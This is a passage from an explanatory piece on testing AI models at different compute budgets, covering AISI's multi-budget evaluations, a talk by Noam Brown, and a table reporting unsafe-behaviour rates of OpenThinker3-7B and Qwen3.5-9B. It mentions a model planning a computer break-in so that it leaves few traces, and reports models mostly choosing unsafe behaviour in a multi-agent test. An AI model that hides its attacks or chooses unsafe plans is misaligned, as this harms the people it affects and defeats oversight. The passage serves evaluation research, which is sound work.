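Someone who wants to know whether a model can break into a computer may not care whether the gain came from planning or from further learning. The difference does matter for Garfinkel's worry about secrecy, because a model that works out the attack beforehand may leave only one trace, compared with the hundred left by a model that breaks in after a hundred real attempts.

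AISI now tests leading models at several budgets. It is trying to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result by checking whether larger budgets still let a model complete harder tasks. It is also developing ways to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher known for his work on game-playing AI, argued for a similar change in a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*. He wanted companies' rules for handling dangerous capabilities to account for realistic heavy use, and evaluators to replace single scores with curves showing performance at different budgets.

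A capability curve doesn't show whether a model would behave differently with more time. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) includes a small test of how two models with public weights behave at two budgets.

| Model | Token limit | Valid answers | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-7B | 4,098 | 3.8% | 99.5% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 32,768 | 55.9% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4,098 | 13.7% | 100% |
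| Qwen3.5-9B | 32,768 | 91.3% | 93.2% |

Both models looked safer with the larger budget, the opposite of what Yudkowsky's worry might suggest, but they rarely gave a valid answer with the smaller one, so those scores are weak evidence of what they would have chosen. With the larger budget, Qwen3.5-9B nearly always gave a valid answer, and its behaviour was still mostly unsafe. A test for the change Carlsmith described would need to start with a budget large enough for a model to finish its reasoning, then increase it to see whether the model starts choosing different kinds of plan.
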